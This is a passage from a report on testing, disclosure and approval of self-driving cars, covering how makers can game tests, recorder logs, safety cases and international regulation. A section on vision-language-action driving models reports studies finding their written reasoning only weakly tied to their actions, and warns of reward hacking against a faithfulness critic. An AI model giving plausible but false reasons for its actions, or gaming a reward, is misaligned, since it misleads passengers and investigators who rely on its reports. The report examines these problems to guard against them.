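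If the simulator draws dark skin badly at night, a swap test's results reflect that flaw rather than how the car responds to real people, so testers should confirm a sample with real camera images or with dummies on the track. Swap tests also keep the street the same. They would miss a car that drives equally well around everyone on the same road but worse in districts with faded markings and broken street lights, even if one group makes up most of the residents there. Testers need to compare results by district to find this problem.

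### How a test can mislead

If a maker knows the test scenarios in advance, it can prepare the car for those scenarios and no others. For example, a car may learn that a dummy cyclist always appears beside the third lamp post on the test track. Testers should publish the requirements and the types of scenario but keep the specific scenarios secret.

A large number of runs can also give false confidence. Suppose the 3,000 passes come from 30 simulated roads, with 100 small variations on each. If the car handles a road well once, it will probably do so again. With a correlation of 0.2 between passes on the same road, 3,000 passes provide only about as much information as 144 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 21 in 1,000. Adding variations to the same 30 roads would barely help, so testers need more roads.

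A test also loses its value if engineers have trained the car on the same scenes. This can happen by accident, for example when testing and training use different seconds of the same recorded drive. Testers should keep whole drives, and preferably whole districts, out of the training data.

A maker can also change the pass mark after it has the result. Suppose a car commits five violations in 3,000 passes, all at between 1.45 and 1.49 metres. The maker says its measurements can be wrong by 5 centimetres and counts all five as compliant. The upper bound falls from 3.5 to 1 in 1,000, although the car's driving has not changed. An allowance for error may be reasonable, but it must go into the test plan beforehand, along with less obvious details such as whether the gap starts at the car's door or its mirror. The allowance should also normally make the test harder to pass, as the 22-centimetre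 margin for simulation does.

Repeating the test has a similar effect. A car with a true violation rate of 1 in 1,000 passes has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 passes without a violation. If the maker can try ten times with fresh scenarios, it has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To keep the overall chance at 5 per cent, each attempt would need to require about 5,300 clean passes.

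The approval authority, or a laboratory that answers to it, should hold the hidden tests. The maker has too much to gain from seeing them, and a laboratory that the maker chooses and pays has a reason to please it. In Britain the VCA and DVSA are the obvious candidates because they already work together on assessing automated cars.

The maker would hand over a sealed copy of its software before the authority draws the scenarios at random, so that nobody could have prepared the car for them. If the scenarios have to run on the maker's own simulator, the authority should supervise the runs and treat those scenarios as public afterwards. The maker needs full recordings of any failure to repair it, and the authority needs to replace each scenario the maker receives. The authority should also record every attempt, including those the maker abandoned.

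The authority should let other people write some of the test scenarios. Akintunde and colleagues want people with little power over a system's design to be able to test it against their own concerns. Cyclists, wheelchair users and parents near a school could each submit scenarios, and the authority could keep some of these hidden from every maker.

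## Deciding what must be disclosed, and to whom

Suppose a self-driving car passes a cyclist at 1.2 metres when its maker has set a minimum of 1.5. The cyclist may want to know what the minimum is, why the car broke it, and whether anyone has a record of the pass. People call all three answers "transparency", but a maker can provide one without the others. For example, it can publish the minimum and still be unable to explain why a car broke it, or keep complete logs and never tell the public what the minimum is.

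| Who needs it | Intended behaviour | Explanation of one decision | Recorded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The full behaviour specification | Causes of a sample of failures, with the tests behind them | Totals and trends for the fleet |
| Crash investigator | The specification in force that day | A reconstruction that engineers can rerun | The complete log, sensor data and software version |
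| Passenger | A page in plain language | A sentence when the car does something odd | Proof of whether the car was driving itself |
| Other road users | What to expect, such as the gap when a car overtakes | A signal of what the car is about to do, and an answer to complaints | Access after a crash |

A pedestrian at the kerb needs to know within a second or two whether the car has detected her, so a specification is no use to her. *AI4People* (Lütge, Poszler and colleagues, 2021), a set of ethical guidelines for the car industry, suggests light strips on the outside of the car, with cool colours for distant obstacles and warm colours for near ones. It adds that researchers still have to find out which displays work best.

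### The levels of IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, grades the transparency of autonomous systems from 0 (none) to 5, separately for users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A claim of "level 4 transparency" therefore means little unless the maker names the group. The levels for users are roughly as follows, with examples for a robotaxi.

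| Level | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written information on how the system behaves | A guide to how the car overtakes |
| 2 | Interactive training | A simulated trip in an app |
| 3 | An explanation of what the system just did, on request | A "Why did we stop?" button |
| 4 | An explanation of what it would do in a given situation, on request | "What would you do if an ambulance came?" |
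| 5 | Continuous explanations adapted to the user | A commentary with more detail for a nervous passenger |

For investigators, the scale rises from basic logs towards recordings of the system's decisions and the reasons for them. A maker can use the levels to set a target before designing the car, and an assessor can use them to grade the finished product. The highest level is not always best, since few passengers want commentary throughout a trip.

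The standard also defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of an action. A "Why did we stop?" button that gives a plausible but false answer would appear to meet level 3 but fail this definition.

### What the recorder can prove

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 require automated vehicles to carry a data storage system that records safety-relevant data and makes it available for oversight, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Such a record can be brief. Under an older UN regulation, No. 157 on motorway lane-keeping systems, the recorder logs when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision or serious fault. Each entry has a date and time.

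Under current British law, an injured person can claim from the car's insurer without proving fault only if the car was driving itself. In a response to the Department for Transport, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers objected that the injured person has to prove this and has no way of doing so. The car's log could prove it, if the claimant can get hold of it. The association wants the law to presume that a car capable of driving itself was doing so unless the insurer shows otherwise.

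The log also has to still be available when someone makes a claim. The Law Commission of England and Wales and Scottish Law Commission (2022) consulted on a duty to give data to insurers and on storing the recorder's data for three years, the usual time limit for an injury claim in Britain.

A list of events cannot show why a learned driving policy chose its path. An entry for emergency braking at 17:42:08 looks the same whether the model detected a cyclist late, wrongly predicted that she would stop, or had learned to accept a small gap to save time. To distinguish these causes, an investigator needs the sensor data, the exact software version, the path the policy proposed and any change a guardrail made to it. Engineers can then rerun the policy on the same few seconds and change one detail at a time, as they do when diagnosing faults before release. Rerunning the policy shows which inputs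 affected its choice, but this is less than a reason in the human sense. The method also works only if the maker has kept every version it released.

A car cannot store everything it records. If each of eight cameras produces 10 megabits a second (an assumed figure), an hour of driving fills 36 gigabytes. Keeping only the 30 seconds before and after an event takes about 600 megabytes, but what is saved then depends on what counts as an event. A recorder that saves footage only after a collision would miss a pass at 1.1 metres, so the maker should also save footage whenever a guardrail intervenes or the measured gap falls below the minimum.

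That still misses a cyclist the sensors never detected. The car should save some stretches of footage at random, and keep recent footage long enough to give people time to complain. ITS UK's *Call for Evidence* (2025), the industry association's response to the British government, suggests websites where the public already shares dashcam footage as another source.

### Why Britain left explainability out of its principles

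In its June 2025 *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence*, the Department for Transport proposed leaving explainability, cyber resilience and the ability to drive without human monitoring out of the principles it was drafting for self-driving vehicles. The department called explainability a "core enabler of regulating AI safety" and expected it to help both the regulator that oversees cars in use and the inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. But it also described explainability as a developing area of research and said that the wider regulatory framework might set expectations for it.

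A year later the Department for Transport stood by that decision. It explained in its consultation that the principles focus on how the vehicle drives, while other parts of the regime cover companies' duties, such as cooperating with investigations and sharing what they learn.

The Department for Transport reports that 61 people and organisations answered the question about the three omissions. About 37 (61 per cent) agreed with the department, 16 (26 per cent) disagreed and 8 (13 per cent) didn't know. The question covered all three subjects at once, and many of those who disagreed objected to the omission of cyber resilience, so the figures don't show how many wanted a principle on explainability. Those who did want one argued that people will not trust cars whose behaviour they cannot understand, and that leaving the principle out could weaken ethical oversight and make unfair treatment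 harder to challenge. No disability group responded to the call for evidence.

Some supporters of the decision attached conditions. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents told the Department for Transport that it agreed in principle, provided robust rules elsewhere covered the same ground. It warned that leaving explainability out could weaken ethical oversight of unusual cases. It also argued that comparing crash figures is not enough, and that authorities must understand how a system makes decisions and handles uncertainty. ITS UK agreed with the omission too, but wanted assessors to examine explainability before deployment, and wanted the safety case to cover ethical dilemmas. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.)

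The department is right that driving well and explaining driving decisions are different abilities, and that a test of one need not include the other, but its replacement for the explainability principle is weak. For cyber security, the consultation refers readers to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, which sets out the government's emerging approach. The consultation gives no equivalent for explainability. The framework document also states that both the authority that authorises vehicles and the regulator that oversees them in use will consider the statement of principles. Explainability is therefore missing from a text that both bodies will use, and the only replacement so far is worded as a "may".

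The European Union's AI Act requires record-keeping and transparency, but these duties apply to cars indirectly. Fernández Llorca et al. explain that the European Commission must build the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into the detailed rules it adopts on vehicle approval. The requirements concern "safety components", and it is unclear which parts of a self-driving car count, because nearly every part that matters for safety is also necessary for the car to work.

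If the only principle were that cars should explain their decisions, the easiest way to comply would be to install a model that produces fluent explanations. Recent experiments give good reason to distrust those explanations.

### When the car gives its reasons in words

Some driving models, called vision-language-action models, write out their reasoning before they produce a path. For example, a model might write that the car will slow down because a van is pulling out. A passenger or investigator who reads this will naturally assume that the van caused the car to slow. But according to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, some designs produce the text and the path from the same visual features without making the path depend on the text. Long written reasoning is also too slow for driving in real time. A faster model trained on such reasoning may drive better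 but lose any link between its text and its driving.

The training data can add to the problem. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) assembled about 50,000 driving samples from 61 kinds of scenario. A language model, GPT-4.1, wrote the reasoning for each sample after being shown the path the human driver went on to take. Human experts checked about 5,000 of these explanations and sent back only two. The explanations were therefore plausible, but no driver had confirmed them.

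The researchers then trained several versions of a driving model, leaving out a different input each time. Removing the written reasoning made little difference to the planning scores, but removing the text that gave the car's speed, recent movement and route lowered them sharply. A version with that text but no camera images or reasoning matched or beat the complete model. Further training by reinforcement learning, meant to strengthen the link between reasoning and path, did not restore that link. The model had learned a shortcut like those behind causal confusion, though it still wrote sensible sentences about the traffic.

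Comparing separately trained models cannot show whether the path of any one model depends on its own words. To test that, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, took four finished models and edited their reasoning while keeping the scene the same. They reversed the stated decision, borrowed one from a different scene, replaced the text with meaningless symbols, or deleted it. A model might react to any change of wording, so they also paraphrased each reason without altering its meaning and subtracted the effect:

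$$\Delta_T=D(a_T,a_{\text{self}})-D(a_{\text{para}},a_{\text{self}})$$

Here $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path that follows from the model's own reasoning, $a_T$ is the path after the edit, $a_{\text{para}}$ is the path after the paraphrase, and D is the distance between two paths. As an invented example, suppose reversing the decision moves the path by 30 centimetres and paraphrasing moves it by 20, so the change of meaning accounts for 10 centimetres. The researchers also blanked out the cameras for comparison. If that moves the path by 4 metres, changing the meaning of the stated reason has one-fortieth of the effect of removing the images.

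In the real experiment, changing the meaning moved the paths only a little compared with blanking the cameras, across models and benchmarks. The researchers also erased the object in a model's stated reason from the video, along with its shadow and reflections, and reran the model. They prepared edited scenes for 157 objects from the stated reasons of Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, 164 from those of its relative Alpamayo-R1 and 104 from those of AutoVLA. They concluded from the two experiments together that the stated reasoning is only weakly connected to the driving.

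*CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave models contradictory instructions for the same scene, such as to brake hard, turn or accelerate aggressively. The models planned nearly identical paths whenever they had either camera images or a record of their own recent movement. Alpamayo-1.5's reasons had no measurable influence on its path in any condition.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports a conflicting result. It tested three models in a driving simulator, using a test called VLADriveBench, and found that the reasoning of Alpamayo-1.5 does shape its actions, while that of ORION does not. The ORION result is unsurprising because its planner uses an internal signal rather than the written text. The disagreement over Alpamayo-1.5 may come from how the effect was measured. VLADriveBench sorted actions into speeding up, holding speed and slowing down, so a slight change of speed can move an action from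 one class to another while hardly altering the path. Until someone runs both measurements on the same scenes, a maker should assume that a stated reason is unreliable unless its own tests show otherwise.

A model can also respond to the wrong things in the picture. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* reports that hiding irrelevant objects changed models' decisions about as often as hiding relevant ones, while people changed their decisions only when the hidden object was relevant.

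Developers are trying to make a model's written reasoning affect how it drives. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025), from Nvidia and two American universities, describes a model that drafts a plan, reasons about what the plan would lead to, and revises it before driving. This improved the accuracy of the path by up to 17.6 per cent and safety measures by 20.5 per cent. However, a model can drive better after writing out its reasoning even if that reasoning is not a true account of why it drove as it did.

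*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) trains a planner on about 100,000 scenarios, rewarding faithful reasoning as well as accurate driving. A learned critic scores faithfulness, so the planner may learn to get high scores without reasoning faithfully, as in other cases of reward hacking. *Drive the Thoughts* proposes checking during the drive that the car's stated reason matches its path. This would catch a car that reports slowing down and then accelerates, but not one that slows for a different reason from the one it gives.

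A maker that wants to show passengers the reasons for a car's actions can first test whether those reasons are accurate. It collects, say, 200 scenes in which the model's stated reason for slowing is a pedestrian and nothing else requires the car to slow. It then erases the pedestrian from each scene and runs the model again. If the car still slows in 80 of them, the explanation was wrong or incomplete 40 per cent of the time. If the model fails the test, the maker can still display what the car has detected and what it is doing, without claiming that one caused the other.

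Fixed rules are a better source of reasons. If a guardrail blocks an overtake because the view ahead is 160 metres and the rule requires 200, the log contains the actual cause, and the screen can show it.

### A disclosure sheet

Much of what people need to know about a car's learned ethics is how the car behaves over thousands of drives, which an explanation of a single decision cannot show. The maker can describe these patterns in a document of a few pages and issue a new one with every software version.

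| Part | Everyone sees | The regulator also sees |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and priorities | Limits that protect people outside the car, which requirement wins in a conflict, and which values the maker chose itself | All other thresholds |
| Data and raters | Where the recordings come from, how many people judged them, how the maker recruited them, and how many of them cycle or walk | Agreement for each type of scene, and everything the maker excluded |
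| Known unwanted behaviours | What the car does, where and how often, and what the maker is doing about it | The diagnosis, and repairs that failed |
| Guardrails | What each rule does and how often it intervenes | The log of each intervention |
| Test results | Failures, number of trials and upper bound, for each group of road users and type of scenario | Recordings of the failures |
| Changes since the last version | What changed, and which results got worse | The full comparison |

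The entries below are for an invented system, "Kestrel 4.2". All the figures are made up.

| Part | Entry for Kestrel 4.2 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Known unwanted behaviours | At dusk, starts slowing for cyclists 31 m away on average, against 38 m in daylight. Too few dusk recordings in training. Limited to 20 mph at dusk until retrained. |
| Guardrails | The 1.5 m cyclist rule intervened 42 times in 210,000 passes (1 in 5,000). Version 4.1: 20 times in 180,000 (1 in 9,000). The gap still fell below 1.5 m in three cases, the closest at 1.31 m. |
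| Test results | Passing cyclists by day: 2 violations in 6,300 passes, so the rate is below 1 in 1,000. By night: none in 600, so the rate is below 5 in 1,000 (both with 95% confidence). |

The disclosure includes facts that the maker might prefer to leave out of an advertisement. The guardrail now intervenes almost twice as often, a sign that the learned policy has got worse at passing cyclists. A cycling group could also reasonably ask why the maker released the car for night driving after only 600 test passes.

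The sheet should show the intervention figure beside the test results, because a guardrail that seldom intervenes may be supervising an excellent policy or failing to detect cyclists. It should count interventions per pass rather than per million miles, since the per-mile figure would fall if the fleet did more of its driving on motorways, where there are no cyclists.

### Trade secrets, privacy and gaming

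Makers object that disclosure helps their competitors. The objection is fair for training recordings, model designs and the software that finds rare scenes, which cost a lot to build, but weak for passing distances, which a rival can measure by following the car. Nothing in the public column above would let another company copy the system. A maker that wants to withhold one of those entries should have to give the regulator a written reason and note on the published sheet that something is missing.

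Privacy is a stronger objection, especially to releasing raw data. Footage from eight cameras contains faces, number plates and the front doors of people who never chose to take part, and trip logs reveal where passengers live and worship. Publishing only totals avoids most of this, but small totals can identify people. If a sheet reports one near miss with a wheelchair user in a small town in March, neighbours may know who it was, so the maker should combine places or months until the numbers are larger. The maker can get results for each group of road users from simulated people and paid volunteers on a track, without collecting the characteristics of strangers on the street.

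The last worry is that other road users will take advantage of what they learn. Lütge and colleagues warn that drivers may become more aggressive around automated cars, and pedestrians may step out in front of them, because they know that the cars keep a safe distance. People will discover most of this by watching, whatever the maker publishes, but some numbers are still worth withholding. If drivers knew exactly how small a gap makes the car give way at a merge, they could force their way in every time. A cyclist who knows that cars must leave 1.5 metres can't exploit that number, but can use it to support a complaint. A workable rule is to publish the limits that protect people and withhold the thresholds that determine when the car gives way.

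Disclosing material to regulators rather than the public largely answers all three objections, because regulators can inspect footage under confidentiality rules and study the merging thresholds without revealing them. Lütge and colleagues propose that each country consider designating a body that may examine a car's code and data after a fatal crash. They consider complete real-time oversight impractical and unwarranted. But a regulator that waits for a death would miss nearly every close pass and rolling stop. It should also be able to request the same material after a cluster of complaints, or when a guardrail's intervention rate jumps.

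Confidential access also requires the public to trust that the regulator examines the files and understands what it finds. The regulator can support that trust by publishing how many files it requested, how many failures it reran itself and what it made the maker change. Publishing this doesn't reveal trade secrets or passengers' addresses.

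## Getting approval from regulators

The regulator still has to decide whether the specification, test results and disclosure sheet justify letting the car onto the road. Six hundred clean passes at night, for example, are weak evidence that the car is safe at night if the maker ran them all on well-lit streets. The maker has to write a safety case explaining what each result supports and why.

### Building the argument

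Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a safety case under the new UN rules as a set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "at night, the car leaves a cyclist too little room in fewer than 1 in 200 passes". The evidence might be 600 test passes without a violation. The argument might be that those passes support the claim because testers drew the scenes at random from the night-time conditions in the operational design domain, allowed for the simulator's error and used the software awaiting release. If any of these reasons is untrue, the passes no longer support the claim.

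In a safety case, the maker divides a broad claim into narrower ones until a document or test result can support each one directly. In their 2020 paper *A Safety-Case Approach to the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, the British researchers Catherine Menon and Rob Alexander extend the method to ethics. To apply it to risk, the maker states how the car should distribute risk between people, argues that the design achieves this and attaches the evidence, as it would for the brakes. The method can't establish which distribution is right, but the maker has to put the choice in writing, so an assessor can reject it even if the evidence is sound.

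A maker that claims its car does not shift risk onto cyclists first has to define "shift". Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers injure 100 car occupants and 20 cyclists over a certain distance, and automated cars injure 40 occupants and 18 cyclists. Cyclist injuries have fallen by 10 per cent, but cyclists' share of all injuries has risen from 17 to 31 per cent. An assessor would therefore accept the claim if the test is the number of injured cyclists, but reject it if the test is their share. The number is the better test for approval, because a limit on the share would penalise a maker for protecting occupants well. But when injuries fall by 60 per cent for occupants and only 10 per cent for cyclists, the assessor should ask whether the car could give cyclists more room without making occupants much less safe.

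With "shift" defined as an increase in cyclists' risk compared with competent and careful human driving, the branch might look like this.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The specification puts cyclists' safety above journey time | The specification, with the maker's own value choices marked, and cyclists' comments on it | A conflict that the priorities don't settle |
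| The learned policy does not trade a cyclist's space for time | Simulated passes in which only the length of the delay changes | Gaps that shrink as the wait grows |
| The car detects cyclists early enough | Detection distances by day, at dusk and at night | Too few cyclists in one of these conditions |
| Guardrails catch close passes that the policy still proposes | Intervention logs, and tests with deliberate sensor errors | A cyclist whom both the policy and the guardrail miss |
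| Cyclists' injuries stay at or below the benchmark after release | Crash reports and the number of passes | Too few passes, or a benchmark that includes drunk drivers |

The maker cannot support the last claim before release, so it should say in advance what would disprove it. Suppose the benchmark is one collision in five million passes, and the fleet makes 14.6 million passes a year. Cars that only matched the benchmark would have about 2.9 collisions a year. They would have none in about one year in 20, so even a first year without collisions would be only modest evidence that the cars are safer. They would have seven or more by chance in only 3 per cent of years. The safety case could commit the maker to stop the cars overtaking cyclists if the fleet reaches seven collisions in a year, and could set a much earlier warning based on close passes.

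### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes common technical rules for vehicles, approved two texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is also for countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. The two texts share technical content. They cover systems that perform the whole driving task under defined conditions, including ones that may ask a person to take over, but exclude driver assistance.

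The maker has to run a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until after release. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft of the GTR, this system includes periodic independent audits from inside and outside the company. For learned ethics, an auditor could ask who may change the penalty for delay and who can overrule that person.

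The safety case must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. In addition to the maker's own tests, the authority may ask for demonstrations, audits or further testing. After release, the maker must monitor the cars. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, describes three kinds of report: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends.

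A co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict test methods and pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley likewise found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft GTR. If a car passes cyclists at 1.2 metres, the assessor therefore has to judge it against the maker's own claims, local traffic law and the human benchmark, rather than fail it automatically.

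The "competent and careful driver" benchmark can be interpreted in many ways. A proposed passage for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls it a "general concept" and would have makers explain how they determine and apply it, without presuming that any one approach is better. Suppose that sober, attentive drivers injure 6 cyclists in 100 million passes and driving examiners injure 4 (both figures are invented). A car that injures 5 meets the benchmark only if the maker chooses the first group for comparison. The safety case should therefore include the choice of group as a separate claim and give reasons for it.

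Consumer Reports told NHTSA that comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria. It also warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless an independent party evaluates them. The second warning applies mainly to countries without prior approval, but an authority that reads a safety case without rerunning any of the tests provides little more assurance than no review.

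In a September 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific assessment provisions, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. In another paper, Britain considers letting a supplier get approval for a driving system separately from the car. This would avoid repeated assessments, but Britain warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Separate approval would be a particular problem for a carmaker that buys a learned policy, because it may never see the training data behind its safety case.

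### Why Regulation 185 is not yet in force

After the June vote, member countries of the 1958 agreement on vehicle rules can still object to the draft of Regulation 185 before it enters into force. A depositary notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, opened a six-month period for objections. Unless more than one-fifth of the members object in that time, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force the same day.

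The period ends on 30 January 2027, so in early December 2026 nobody can yet hold an approval under Regulation 185. UN News reported in June that the rules would probably enter into force in about a month, but under the notice this regulation cannot take effect that early. A country can agree to the regulation but declare that it will not start applying it when it enters into force.

The World Forum's vote established GTR 26 without a further objection period, but it is a template that binds carmakers only once a country writes it into its own law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member of the separate 1998 agreement should start its national process for adopting the text, and give written reasons if it decides it cannot.

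Countries that apply Regulation 185 will recognise one another's approvals. If one authority approves a car whose maker chose its own minimum gap, the car could therefore enter other markets too. Under the proposed guidance, makers should account for national differences when they apply the human benchmark. An authority concerned about a particular difference, such as a local law on passing distance, should raise it before another country approves the car.

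### What the texts say about ethics and AI

The draft GTR required that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision". If the car cannot avoid one, it must "aim to mitigate its severity". "Severity" could mean the total harm or the harm to the car's own occupants. In the bridge example from the first section, driving off the bridge causes the least total harm, while hitting the bus is better for the occupants. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describes the last amendments to the companion draft of Regulation 185 as mostly editorial, apart from changes on fallback and data recording, so the quoted wording probably survived to the final version.

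The clearest ethical argument during the drafting was over whether "other road users" should include animals. An expert from Sentient Futures, a group that campaigns on the interests of animals, proposed including them in May 2026. The rules protect other road users from unreasonable risk, so the definition affects who is protected. Other experts noted that an annex already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether a car would have to respond to insects. They put the question off until July. A follow-up proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have the safety case cover both people who know the traffic rules and children, animals and others who can't be expected to respond predictably. A maker should cover the second group even if the proposal is rejected, because children run into the road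 and a car that swerves for a dog may endanger a cyclist.

The draft GTR contained a statement on AI that the carmakers' and suppliers' associations, OICA and CLEPA, wanted to clarify. UNECE lists their December 2025 paper on it. But Sidley, Inside Global Tech and Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, include no separate duty to document training data or the people who judged it among the main duties they set out. Sidley adds that the draft mandates no specific technology. An assessor who knows to ask can still reach the training data through the safety case, by asking what supports the claim that the car has not learned to pass too closely.

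### The unfinished work on AI

The World Forum adopted a first text on AI in vehicles in June 2024, as a set of "considerations". The drafters had presented it in 2023 as a resolution, then downgraded it to a guidance document because it was not mature enough. Canada and the European Commission saw no need to endorse it at that stage, while OICA wanted an endorsement. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises the text, which defines terms and recommends that makers consider safety, security, the environment and "societal impacts", validate AI systems before deployment and respect data protection. These recommendations do not specify how many raters a maker's dataset needs.

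A working group on AI, which Britain and Germany proposed in 2025, produced a more detailed draft in May 2026. The draft sorts the risks into six categories, covering a system from its design to its use on the road, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The last column of the table below applies each category to a car that overtakes cyclists.

| Category | Risk named in the draft | What it could mean for cyclists |
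|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Insufficient documentation and governance | Nobody recorded who chose the penalty for delay |
| Specification | Improper definition of intended use | The written limits assume dry roads |
| Model and training | Black-box behaviour, lack of robustness | A small change in the light alters the gap |
| Data management | Data poisoning, shift between training and use | The recordings come from cities with few cyclists |
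| Verification and validation | Insufficient test coverage | Only 600 test passes took place at night |
| Operation | Conditions that drift over time, limited failure detection | Faster electric bikes become common |

For each risk, the draft gives illustrative practices from standards, research and regulation. It comes closer than the 2024 text to the preconditions for learned ethics because it covers specification, data and testing. But it is a reference document, and it isn't finished. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the World Forum extended the group's mandate by a year so the group could submit a formal document in June 2027. In July the chairs offered to help rework the draft because of "structural shortcomings".

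Japan has raised end-to-end systems separately, in the group responsible for Regulation 185. In its October 2026 paper, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan recognises that these systems respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, which makes them cheaper to deploy. It is concerned that results are difficult to reproduce, that people can see little of how such a system decides, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Japan doesn't propose requirements yet. It suggests identifying the issues, then discussing them along with possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and only then considering amendments.

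*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide that also follows the UN process, reports that seven members, including China, the European Union, Japan and the United States, asked the World Forum in November 2026 to authorise the second phase of work. They plan to finish a first round of draft amendments by January 2028 and the last by January 2029. The original text could enter into force no sooner than a year after the working party approved it in January 2026. If the amendments move at the same pace, binding rules on end-to-end systems would arrive in early 2029 at best, and perhaps not until 2030.

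### National and regional rules

The European Union already has binding rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). As adopted in 2022, the regulation forbids weighting people by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. It also forbids giving the lives of people inside the vehicle priority over those of people outside. A car that hits the bus because it counts only its own occupants would break this second rule. The rule makes the European text more explicit on risk sharing than the quoted UN wording. The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026, and applicants should use that version. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring Regulation 185 into its approval system soon after adoption.

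Germany put a similar rule into its Road Traffic Act in 2021. An autonomous vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm to different legal interests is unavoidable, the system must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority. If danger to human lives is unavoidable, the system may not weight those lives by personal characteristics. The Act makes the ethics commission's best-known rule law, but like that rule, it doesn't specify how much room a car should leave a cyclist in routine driving.

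Britain plans to require technical approval for a vehicle, then authorisation as self-driving under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Gardner expects international standards to play a central role in technical approval. The ten draft principles described earlier apply at the authorisation stage. Ministers still have to make much of the Act's secondary legislation on approval, authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring. For now, companies running vehicles without a safety driver have to use the pilot scheme.

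The United States has no federal approval process for automated driving. Makers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, none of which covers how an automated system drives, and NHTSA can investigate and order recalls afterwards. Federal law requires those standards to be specific and objective, which is one reason Sidley thinks the country almost certainly won't copy the GTR into its regulations. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA opened a docket to update its voluntary guidance, with comments due by 31 July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the possible chapters include safety cases, behavioural competencies, testing and obeying the laws of several jurisdictions, but there is none on ethical choices or training data. The public seems to want more than guidance. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 68 per cent of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated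 vehicles than for ordinary cars, and 3 per cent wanted looser ones.

California fills part of the gap with permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that carries paying passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. To deploy a car, its maker must define the operational design domain, certify that the car can obey traffic law there, and describe its testing. The DMV can suspend a permit, which is faster than a federal recall. The DMV has been revising these rules since 2025, so applicants should check which version is in force when they apply.

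China has replaced its draft with a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, published on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* explains that the standard uses the same human benchmark as the GTR but adds requirements for particular scenarios. Each application goes through a review of the company's safety capability, an audit of its safety file and confirmatory tests by a third party. Makers must also tell users about the system's limits, both in the manual and through dashboards, websites and other channels.

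Two other Chinese proposals are relevant to checking learned choices. A draft traffic law would require an automated vehicle to pass a test, at a qualified institution, of whether it follows traffic rules, and a consultation on methods for such a test opened in September. On 10 November a standards committee published six draft guides on AI in vehicles, which would not be mandatory, with comments due by 10 December. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists separate guides on developing and testing end-to-end models, as well as guides on data security and risk governance.

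The table compares the regimes with the preconditions from earlier sections. "Required" means the rules explicitly include at least part of the step. "Implied" means a maker could hardly meet another duty without taking the step. Several entries are matters of judgement.

| Regime | Behaviour specification | Data checks | Guardrails | Tests | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) and GTR 26 | Implied | Implied | Omitted | Required | Required, to authorities |
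| EU 2022/1426 | Required for unavoidable risk to life, otherwise implied | Implied | Omitted | Required | Required, to authorities |
| Germany | Required for unavoidable harm, otherwise implied | Omitted | Omitted | Required | Required, to authorities |
| Britain (planned) | Implied by the draft principles | Required in the draft principles | Omitted | Required | Required, to regulators |
| United States, federal | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Required for certain crashes |
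| California | Implied | Omitted | Omitted | Required | Required, to the state |
| China (from July 2027) | Implied | Implied | Omitted | Required, partly by a third party | Required, to authorities and users |

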